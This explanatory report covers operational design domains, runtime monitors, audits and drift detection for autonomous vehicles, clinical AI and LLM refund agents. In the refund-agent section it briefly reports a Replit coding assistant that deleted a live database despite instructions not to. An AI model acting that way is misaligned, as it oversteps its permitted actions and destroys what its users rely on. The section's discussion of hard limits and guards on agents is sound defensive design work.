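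In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute also wants better federal data. It could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because the company volunteers its driverless mileage, which its competitors do not have to disclose. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that dashboards of overall figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A low average does not show whether the remaining crashes share a cause that the company could fix.

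### What the AI Act still leaves out

Nessler and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, and several of their complaints still apply to the final law. The draft required "sufficiently representative" test data, a phrase they called meaningless unless the data is a random sample from a well-defined distribution, drawn after training. Article 10 still contains the phrase and does not mention random sampling. But the Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, which meets part of the objection.

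They also complained that the draft set no testable level of quality and did not require developers to derive one from the risks. The Act's article on risk management now requires providers to choose metrics and thresholds before testing, but a provider doesn't have to show how a threshold follows from its risk assessment. It must take account of the setting in which people will use the system, but doesn't have to describe it precisely enough for anyone to draw a sample from it.

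The Act still regulates training data, a practice that Nessler and colleagues call futile at best. They are right that representative training data do not guarantee an accurate or fair model, and that only tests on the finished model can show what it does. But this is a reason to add those tests while keeping the rules on training data. In Amsterdam, for example, asking about the training data might have exposed Smart Check's problem early.

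The paper criticises the draft for not distinguishing between systems that stay fixed, systems that receive regular updates and systems that adapt by themselves. This criticism applies less to the Act, which doesn't use these categories but has rules on feedback in systems that keep learning and on changes that a provider plans in advance. The paper also criticises the omission of military systems, which remain outside the Act.

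### What would an auditor check?

Even a well-designed test needs someone to judge whether it supports the provider's claim. Owotogbe and colleagues set out what this involves in October 2026. They drew 43 requirements for a robustness audit from a review of 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. They added one more after two respondents pointed out that the list left out components from other companies.

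An auditor who followed the 44 requirements would begin with the claim rather than the easiest test. For the shuttle, the work might include these checks.

- *The claim.* Does the supplier state the conditions, the failures that count, the acceptance criterion and what it has excluded?
- *The data.* Where did the recordings come from, are the labels correct, and did any of the recordings reach the training process? Are there enough wet evenings and wheelchair users to support a conclusion about them?
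- *The tests.* Which version of the software did the supplier test, with which tools and settings, and could somebody else repeat the work?
- *The whole shuttle.* Could a failure come from the cameras, the brakes or the way they work together, and has the supplier tried to reproduce it?
- *Other companies' components.* What happens if the firm that supplies the map changes it without warning?
- *Repairs.* Did a fix for rain work when the supplier tested it again, and did it make anything else worse?
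- *Responsibility.* Who can stop the service, what do the logs record, and which changes lead to a new assessment?

The auditor's conclusion depends on what they can examine. An auditor who can only give the shuttle inputs and watch its outputs may confirm that it fails in glare but not find out why. One who can examine the network, the training records and the supplier's own test results can say much more. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want the report to state what the auditor could not examine and how that limits the conclusion. They also want it to disclose who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build the system.

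The practitioners agreed with the requirements in about 81% of their ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements they rated met the researchers' standard for strong support. The requirement to involve people according to their risk from a failure had the least support, at 72%. In their comments, some respondents warned against burdening low-risk systems with a full audit, and one said that human reviewers must not become a rubber stamp.

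These ratings are weak evidence that the list is right. The researchers recruited respondents through GitHub and LinkedIn, and about 8% of the people they invited replied. Of the 128 whose answers they used, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. It is also easy for people to agree that an audit should check data quality if they don't have to pay for it. The study received funding from Deloitte, which sells audits but had no role in the study's design or analysis.

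More importantly, nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. There are 44 of them, so a small company might spend its budget on documents and have little left for tests in the rain. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest asking several auditors to assess the same system, some with the requirements and some without, and comparing the tests they choose and their conclusions.

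## What happens when conditions go outside the domain?

Tests inside an ODD give no evidence about what a system does outside it, and most systems that stay in use for long will meet conditions that their designers excluded or never considered. Two medical systems met such conditions around 2020, as did Waymo's driverless taxis in 2026.

### Three systems and what their domains left out

Google's eye-screening software, trained on scans from patients in the United States and India, struggled with dimly lit photographs in Thai clinics, according to *AI in the "Real World"* (2020). *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in eleven clinics, where nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images because their quality was too low.

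Rejecting an image that the software cannot grade is sensible, but here it meant that patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not take time off work or had no car. Some nurses thought the rejected scans showed no disease. The software also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since 6 am and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. The developers had set a minimum image quality but had not allowed for the lighting, internet connections and nurses' workloads that determined how often the clinics could meet it.

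The software did better in a larger Thai trial of 7,651 patients at nine sites between December 2018 and March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that it was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. Specialists re-read every image as a precaution, so the trial can't show how patients would fare without that check. A 2022 comment on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepted that the software was robust but noted that problems with cameras, operators and internet connections still had no validated solutions.

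The Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital warning system described earlier, had a less visible problem. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When they compared a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, the model had given the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic, the software company that developed the model, had reported 76% to 83%. Only about 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients who did have sepsis, it flagged just 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

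Epic had built the model on 2013 to 2015 records from three health systems. In Michigan, no sensor reading was out of range, and a score from a model that doesn't suit a hospital looks like any other score, so it took an outside study to find the problem. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and, according to the health news site STAT, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

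In the 2026 case, the software did detect water that the car might not be able to cross. The car, an empty Waymo, came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. It slowed down but still drove in, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The flood swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a person.

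Waymo's published ODD for California, in its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. It does not mention floodwater. San Antonio is in Texas, so a different description may have applied there, but this gap is easy to leave because a limit on rain doesn't cover the water that rain leaves behind, which can be deepest after the rain has stopped.

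### Sensing the condition

When conditions leave the domain, the system and the people who run it have to:

1. sense the condition;
2. decide that it is past a limit;
3. restrict what the system does, or hand over to a person;
4. reach a minimal risk condition, the safe state for a system that can no longer operate within its limits;
5. record the event;
6. revise the domain or the system.

The Waymo car detected the water, but its software had no rule that made it stop. A *runtime monitor* is meant to prevent this kind of failure by checking during operation whether conditions and outputs are still within limits.

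The simplest monitors measure the conditions listed in the ODD directly. If the campus shuttle's rain sensor reads 6 mm/h and the limit is 5, the shuttle leaves service. Engineers can test this kind of monitor by pouring water on the sensor, and the operator can see exactly why the shuttle stopped. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, are developing a tool for aircraft in which engineers write the ODD once, in a form a computer can read, and use it both to generate test scenarios at the edges of the domain and to build the monitor. This should prevent the common mistake of testing one limit and enforcing another. The work is still at the research stage.

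Direct sensing works only if the sensor measures the right thing in the right place. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding, using National Weather Service alerts to help plan the restrictions. On 20 May, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The water had arrived before any flash flood alert, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Area-wide alerts are useful, but they are a poor substitute for measuring the depth of water on the road ahead.

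A monitor can also share a weakness with the system it checks. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from the system and relying on cameras alone. It added software to detect when the cameras could not see well and warn the driver, but that software also depends on the cameras.

NHTSA has identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor gave no warning until immediately before the impact, or none at all, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's analysis found that a newer version of the monitor might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

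The investigation does not establish that the cars are defective. The monitor's error rate also can't be calculated from nine crashes, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often it warned drivers in time. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for some of the missing figures, including how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, and how long after that it takes to warn the driver and to switch off. It also asked which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise. Any buyer of a runtime monitor could usefully ask the same questions.

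### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

No sensor would have flagged graduation day as outside the shuttle's domain, because nobody had listed black gowns as a condition. To catch cases like this, engineers can use an *out-of-distribution score*, a number that estimates how much each new input differs from the training data.

One simple score uses the model's confidence. If the shuttle's network usually gives its top answer a probability of 98% but gives only 55% for a new image, that image may be unfamiliar. Other methods use the long list of numbers that the network computes internally for each image, and measure how far the new image's list is from those of the training images. Either way, the engineers choose a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when an image's score crosses it.

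These scores measure unfamiliarity, not danger. A student with a surfboard might get a high score even though the shuttle detects her well. A network can also be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data, so a score based on confidence will miss it.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, compared many of these methods on a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It used the same measure as the Michigan study, where 50% means a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones no better than chance. The simple confidence score reached about 85% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, and about 76% when they were similar. One of the better methods reached about 96% on the very different images, but only 78% on the similar ones.

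A score of 78% is less useful than it sounds. If the out-of-distribution scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of the same width, a monitor at 78% would have to raise an alarm on about 70% of familiar images to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. A monitor at 96% would still raise an alarm on about 20% of familiar images. Out-of-distribution scores are therefore better at detecting that a camera has come loose and points at the sky than at detecting a slightly unusual pedestrian, so it makes sense to use them alongside direct sensors.

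### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better monitor can raise more false alarms than real ones when conditions rarely leave the domain. Suppose a system runs for 10,000 hours and conditions are outside its domain in 10 of them. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those 10 hours and a false alarm in 1% of the other 9,990.

| | Hours | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
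| Inside the domain | 9,990 | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |

So there are about 100 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, and only about 9% of the alarms are real. In general, if $q$ is the share of hours outside the domain, $c$ the share of those hours that the monitor catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{qc}{qc + (1-q)f}$$

With exits this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add half a true alarm and leave the share at about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 49%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to 90%. As with Smart Check's flags, the share also depends on how common the real cases are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 hours were outside the domain, 91% of the alarms would be real.

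An operator who has dismissed ten needless alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one, even if it is real. The monitor can still be useful, though. A needless ten-minute stop matters little for the shuttle, and 100 of them would take up about 17 hours out of 10,000. The monitor prevents 9.5 unsafe hours but raises 99.9 needless alarms, so acting on it is worthwhile if an undetected exit is worse than about 11 needless stops. It might not be worthwhile for an airliner that would have to divert each time.

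Requiring a second check to confirm each alarm can cut false alarms. If the second check catches 90% of real exits and gives false alarms 5% of the time, false alarms fall from 99.9 to about 5, and true alarms fall from 9.5 to about 8.6. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both use the same camera.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait before raising one. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that judged each frame separately and was wrong about one in 10,000 would raise about 11 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require a full second of bad frames before an alarm, but in that second the shuttle travels about 4 metres, and a car at 40 mph travels 18.

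A high catch rate is also hard to prove, because real exits are rare. Catching all ten exits would show, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor catches at least 74% of exits. To support a claim of 95%, it would have to catch 59 in a row, which would take about 59,000 hours at this rate. The supplier would also need an independent way to find missed exits, such as checking the monitor's records against a weather station's.

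### Restricting the system or handing over

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, the quickest response is often to restrict the system. Waymo's California filing describes how the company can limit some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. After the Atlanta flood, Waymo stopped service entirely in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been closed since late April, and Nashville soon followed, bringing the total to six cities, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

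Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told TTNews that the pause was responsible but could not be a long-term answer, because people still need to travel in bad weather. That need may be greatest when buses have stopped running. A restriction moves the risk to whatever people use instead, so an operator should find out what that is. If passengers drive themselves through the same storm, suspending the taxis may not make them safer.

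Handing control to a person takes time. If a supervising driver needs five seconds to understand a warning and take over, a car at 60 mph travels 134 metres in that time. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a warning given only when the cameras detect a stationary lorry would come too late. The system has to warn the driver about the fog itself, before any obstacle is in view. NHTSA's view is that the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for the system, or that they had to act.

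Bad weather creates a different problem for a remote operator because it affects every vehicle at once. The university's operator can easily look after three shuttles if each needs help at a random moment. When a cloudburst starts, all three will need help in the same minute. The supplier therefore can't use the average number of alarms to work out how many operators it needs.

### When stopping is not safe

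For a road vehicle, the usual minimal risk condition is a stop, ideally out of the way of traffic. Waymo states in its filing that its software is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever a car meets circumstances outside its operating limits.

A stopped vehicle can still cause harm. During power cuts in San Francisco, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*). In Austin in early May, a Waymo car blocked a lane because of water on the road, although witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). In Atlanta, a journalist said her 20-minute trip took two and a half hours because her car got stuck three times in the storm (AJC, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash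 floods*, 2026). Stopping in a low spot while the water is rising could be worse than driving slowly to higher ground.

The right safe state depends on where the system is when the alarm goes off. The shuttle's supplier could mark places on the route where a stop would block an ambulance or leave passengers on a steep, icy slope, and program the shuttle to move on from them if it can.

An aircraft can't stop in flight. For example, a drone that inspects power lines may use a neural network to choose its path from camera images. Engineers can add a second, much simpler controller that only climbs to a fixed height, flies home by satellite positioning and lands. When the monitor detects that the images have become unreliable, it switches control from the network to the simple controller, which ends the inspection and brings the drone home. Because the simple controller has only a few inputs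 and rules, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the network. This is a form of *degraded operation*, in which the system continues with a reduced task or at a reduced level of performance.

In combat, even that plan may fail, since an enemy can jam satellite positioning. Stopping can be worse, because a stationary vehicle is an easy target. The enemy can also exploit the monitor. If smoke makes a supply vehicle stop, a cheap smoke grenade will stop the whole convoy. A military system may therefore have to operate with risks that would be unacceptable on a public road, and a commander, not the supplier, should decide in advance how much risk to accept.

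Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, similarly argue that a system with runtime monitoring can avoid failing outright by reducing what it does or changing how much risk it accepts. They point out that much of the underlying technology comes from civilian industries and still needs testing under conditions that civilian developers never had to anticipate, which would include smoke grenades.

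Degraded operation is useful in ordinary settings too. The campus shuttle might follow these invented rules.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Rain up to 5 mm/h | Normal service |
| Rain from 5 to 8 mm/h | Drive at 6 km/h to the next stop, let passengers off and wait there |
| Rain above 8 mm/h | Pull over at the nearest marked safe place and call the operator |
| Cameras and laser scanner disagree about the path ahead | Stop at once and call the operator |

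At 6 km/h the shuttle needs about 1.8 metres to stop on a wet path, using the same braking figures as before. If tests show that it can still detect a pedestrian 4 metres away in 8 mm/h of rain, it can finish the trip safely. The supplier has to run those tests because the slower mode has its own domain, with more rain and less speed, which the evidence for normal service does not cover. The shuttle will be in this mode when conditions are worst, but suppliers may be tempted to skip the tests because the mode is rarely used.

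The rules also need a stricter condition for returning to normal service than for leaving it. A shuttle with a single limit of 5 mm/h would keep changing speed if the rain hovered around that level. The supplier could require ten minutes below 4 mm/h before normal service resumes.

In a clinic, the equivalent of a minimal risk condition is another way to get a diagnosis. The Thai nurses already emailed photographs to ophthalmologists, who usually replied within one or two weeks. The clinics could have sent rejected images the same way and asked patients to travel only if an ophthalmologist couldn't read the image either. This would have been slower than an instant result, but it would have spared some patients a wasted journey.

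### Recording the event and revising the domain

An operator can learn from an exit only if it has kept the evidence. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and the regulator thinks this may have led to under-reporting. For each crash, the regulator now wants the software version, the location, the number and type of visibility warnings, the time between the last warning and the crash, and the speed at impact. A shuttle operator could keep a similar record. It should include false alarms and exits that ended safely, because crashes alone are too few to show whether a monitor is improving.

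Restricting the domain is much quicker than extending what the system can do. Waymo added its first flood restrictions on the day of the San Antonio incident, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. But on 11 May the company still had no final remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and the Atlanta car got stuck nine days later. The restrictions also changed the system, and they depended on knowing where a flood was likely, so nobody could be sure they worked until the next storm.

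Waymo's software could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and keep going. Waymo paused freeway trips in four cities in May and recalled 3,871 systems in June. It began to restore freeway driving on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A regulator can also impose a restriction. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into closed construction zones and another tried to pass a police car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an online registry.

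A fix also needs checking in use. In November 2025 Waymo updated its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. It finished on 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update was finished, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This doesn't prove that the fix made no difference, since Waymo's cars were driving more miles and more people may have been watching for the problem. To settle the question, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update.

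Experience can also improve the ODD. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, suggests starting with a fairly coarse description and adding detail where operation shows that a sensor is sensitive to a condition such as low sun. A description that included everything from the start would be too large to use. Waymo, for example, might replace "all rain" with limits on the depth and speed of water on the road, provided its cars can measure them.

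### Slow drift

Each problem so far has involved a condition that somebody could have seen at the time, but some systems get worse so gradually that no reading ever crosses a limit.

Suppose grit scratches the cover over the shuttle's cameras, and the distance at which the shuttle detects a pedestrian shrinks by 1% a week. In daylight rain, that distance starts at 12 metres, and the shuttle needs 7.9 metres to stop. After 42 weeks the detection distance is below 7.9 metres, so the shuttle can no longer stop in time in the rain, even though the rain, light, speed and crowds have stayed within the ODD. Nobody will have noticed a problem on dry days, because the shuttle still detects people 13 metres away and needs only 5.6 metres to stop.

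The surroundings can also change gradually. Students might start riding electric scooters, or come to trust the shuttle and step out in front of it. A hospital's patients might grow older, or its doctors might order a test earlier than they used to, so that the same result no longer means the same thing. The change can also be fast. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed its patients so much that the model was raising false alarms (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

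To detect slow drift, an operator can add up small differences over time. Suppose a supplier runs 50 shuttles, which make 21,000 trips a week between them, and about 1% of trips normally need help from an operator. Each week it takes the percentage of trips that needed help, $x_t$, and updates a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 1.2)$$

The 1.2 is the normal 1% plus a small allowance for chance. The total stays at or near zero when performance is normal, but keeps growing if every week is slightly worse than it should be. The supplier investigates when the total passes 1. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart.

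| Week | Trips needing help | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.7% | 1.5 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 7. An ordinary limit of 2% in any one week would not have done so until week 11.

The method needs a lot of data. A single shuttle makes about 420 trips a week and normally needs help on about four of them, but in roughly one week in eight it will need help seven or more times by chance alone. A university with one shuttle would have to set a higher alarm level and wait longer, or pool its data with other universities.

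The supplier also has to compare results with a fixed starting point, such as the results of the original acceptance test. If the supplier compares each week only with the week before, a loss of 1% a week will always look like noise. Automatic retraining can hide drift in the same way if engineers keep replacing the reference data with recent data.

With many systems, people don't find out quickly whether the output was right. A shuttle's rescues show up the same day, but an eye clinic may not learn that its software missed a case until the patient's sight gets worse. Until then, the clinic can watch the inputs, such as image brightness, patient age and the share of images the software rejects. A change in these is an early warning, though often a false one, because many such changes do no harm. The clinic could also have a specialist check a sample of images every month. The shuttle's supplier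 could similarly put a dummy on the path on a wet day each month and measure how far away the shuttle detects it. A drop in that distance would reveal the scratched cover months before the shuttle failed to stop for a student.

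## Can a general-purpose AI system have an operational domain?

A large language model has no equivalent of the campus shuttle's route. Its maker sells the same model for drafting letters, writing software and answering customers, so it has no single intended purpose. People can also type anything into it, and no instrument can measure how far a message is from the ones the developers tested in the way a rain sensor measures rain.

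Counting the words that differ doesn't work either. "I want to cancel" and "I don't want to cancel" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while "please refund me" and "I'd like my money back" have no words in common and mean the same. The problem is more serious for agents, because their makers connect the model to software tools that can change a booking or send money.

### Describing the use

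One proposal extends the ODD from vehicles to every kind of AI system. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general model as such, because it has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators don't try to do this for aircraft. They certify a particular design against particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate assessment for each use, organised under five categories:

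- the application, such as health or finance;
- the users and other people involved, including those who label the data;
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system a problem comes through, such as its training data or its interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race, disability and language;
- the assets at stake, such as money or data.

Assessors choose an application, then look for hazards in its combinations with the other categories. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the vector is training data and the characteristic is race. The hazard is that a classifier trained on too few images of darker skin misses cancers.

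For a shop's refund agent, the same exercise might lead someone to ask whether the agent turns down more customers who write in poor English. The categories are a useful checklist for someone writing a domain, but they don't set its limits. A tester can tell from "rain up to 5 mm/h" which conditions are in the domain, but can't tell from "finance" which requests are. Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each hazard to later research.

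### Permission as part of the domain

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define an agent's ODD as a certified set of states of the world. Some of the conditions are familiar from those used for vehicles, such as the layout of a building, what the sensors can detect and the time of day. The researchers add conditions on who has authorised what and on social rules such as privacy.

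Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, but Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. The robot could physically go in, but the room is outside its domain because the robot doesn't have permission to enter.

Inside the domain, a second set of limits controls the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and how long it may work before somebody checks on it. For instance, the robot may travel through a dim corridor, but only slowly.

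This approach suits office software well. A refund agent's environment consists mostly of records, and a database can show whether a customer owns an order more reliably than a camera can show whether a path is icy. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which designers turn a general model into a specialised "Job Performer" by surrounding it with documents, tools and approval steps.

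Bensalem and colleagues argue for a design but have not shown that it works in use. It has three layers: one checks the plan against instructions and policy, one checks the domain, and one controls the action. If each works 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, because in the worst case the three 1% failure rates add up.

Nobody yet has a good way to estimate such figures for a language model. Each step of its work depends on earlier ones, so the steps are not independent trials. A builder who replaces the model has to estimate the figures again. The researchers also accept that no adequate measure exists for the distance between meanings, which they would need to calculate how far a request is from the tested ones.

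### Small domains with their own guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define operational domains for the safety equipment rather than for the AI. Because they assume that nobody can fully assure the AI, they want conventional software to guard it. In a car, a single guard that has to work everywhere tends to brake too often and too hard, so they suggest several guards, each for a *micro-ODD*, a small set of conditions that suits one method of detection. In traffic, radar could trigger the emergency brake. On a motorway, cameras that don't rely on AI could look further ahead and slow the car down. Engineers also have to assure the detector that chooses the guard.

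A shop could copy this by having the guard check the courier's record for a parcel that never arrived and the payment record for a double charge. Damaged goods have no such record, so the shop might send those claims to a person or set a lower limit. The detector should rely on the order's status where it can, because a dishonest customer controls the wording of the complaint.

Bloomfield and Rushby are much less hopeful about guarding a general model for every use at once. When a model rewrites an essay, its guard may be unable to tell whether the model is helping someone write in a second language or helping a student cheat. Limiting a model to a specific use makes its hazards easier to predict and removes some of them. For example, a medical advice service does not need its model to answer questions about making chemical weapons. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the makers of general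 models to provide interfaces that let application builders add their own checks.

### A domain for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop that sells household goods uses an agent to chat with customers and issue refunds. The agent's operational domain might look like this, with invented limits.

| Condition | Limit | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up an order, refund an order, pass the chat to a person | Software, which gives the agent no other tools |
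| Customer | Logged in, and the owner of the order | Software |
| Amount | Up to €100 an order and €200 a customer in 30 days, and never more than the customer paid | Software |
| Destination | The card or account that paid | Software |
| Time | Up to 30 days after delivery, or after the due date if nothing arrived | Software, from the courier's records |
| Language | English, French or German | A language detector, which can be wrong |
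| Reason | Item missing, late, faulty or unwanted | Records for missing and late items; otherwise a judgement about meaning |
| Handover | Any request for a person, injury or threat of legal action | A button for the first; otherwise a judgement about meaning |

The first five limits are as firm as a speed limit in the shuttle's software. The refund tool rejects a €140 refund even if the customer's story has persuaded the agent to request it.

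Writing "never refund more than €100" in the agent's instructions is much weaker. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against relying on it where a firm mechanism exists. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), simple checks on a tool's inputs, or fixed requests for confirmation, can enforce many of the rules in agents' policies with few drawbacks. Keeping a rule in the instructions can still be worthwhile, so that the agent doesn't promise a customer a €140 refund that it can't pay.

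*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks like these before each action can also raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because a wrong change to a database may be impossible to undo. If the software blocks a refund for the wrong item, the agent can try again with the right one.

But the software enforces whatever the shop wrote, including its mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into automatic checks, has the same weakness because its checks apply a defective policy exactly as written. If the shop had set a €100 limit per refund instead of per order, the agent could have refunded a €400 sofa in four parts. The limits in the table would still let someone with 50 accounts claim €200 on each, so the shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

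### Limits that depend on meaning

"My kettle never worked" describes a fault, but "I never worked out my kettle" does not. The difference could determine who pays for the return, and no simple rule about words will reliably detect it.

The shop could ask a second language model a narrow question, such as "Does this message report a fault?" *Sapien* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents, allows such questions but gives the second model only the text it needs. The model's answer can add a restriction but never remove one. A customer might trick the model into wrongly answering yes, but the €100 limit would still apply.

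This arrangement protects the shop against wrong actions, while the handover rules cover cases where the agent fails to act. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle gave her an electric shock, and the agent refunds her €30. The refund is correct and within every limit, but nobody at the shop learns that it is selling a dangerous kettle.

For these rules, the shop should accept many false alarms. If 5 of 1,000 chats a day mention an injury, a checker that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the others will send about 45 chats a day to staff. Only about 5 of those will mention an injury, but reading 45 chats is not much work. The checker would still miss about one injury every four days, so someone should also read a sample of the chats it didn't flag.

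Software can only partly check the language limit. It can usually identify the language of a long message, but "OK" could be any of the three languages. The shop also needs test results for each language it lists. *SEATauBench* (2026), for example, adapts customer-service tests for AI agents into Southeast Asian languages. To add Thai, the shop would need Thai tests and staff who can take over a chat in Thai, since a handover to someone who can't read it is not a safe state.

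### Would the agent do the same thing tomorrow?

An agent can stay inside every limit and still be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical conversations and refuses it in the other two. They measure this with a consistency score for each task,

$$C = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1.

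The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, after dropping 24 other airline tasks because of errors in the test. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of it, and made tools fail at random.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, lists each agent's overall reliability score and its scores on the separate measures. The overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent completed 80.0% of tasks and scored 0.85 for consistency. The least accurate completed 16.7% but still scored 0.80 for consistency, largely because it kept failing.

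Most agents handled tool failures well but had more trouble with reworded tasks, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the best overall reliability scored 0.84 on rewording. An agent with that score that completed 75 tasks as first worded would complete about 63 after rewording. Customers never use a standard wording, so 63 is closer to what a shop should expect.

Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, made requests harder by rewording them and adding irrelevant details and corrections. The agents' success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, so they failed almost four times as often. But the test had only 20 tasks, each run twice, and used models that are now old.

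A larger test measured how often agents get the same task right every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and had each model try each task 20 times. Software then checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the company's records and no others.

| Model | Success rate on a single attempt | Tasks it got right all 20 times |
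|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

These results are bad for a company that wants to leave an agent alone with its customers, but it is good news that Opus 5's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would get fewer than one task in 3,000 right 20 times in a row, yet it did so on almost half of them. On the rest, it succeeded about 36% of the time. Kimi-K3 is harder to manage because, outside the 17.6% of tasks it got right every time, it succeeded about 48% of the time, which is close to a coin toss.

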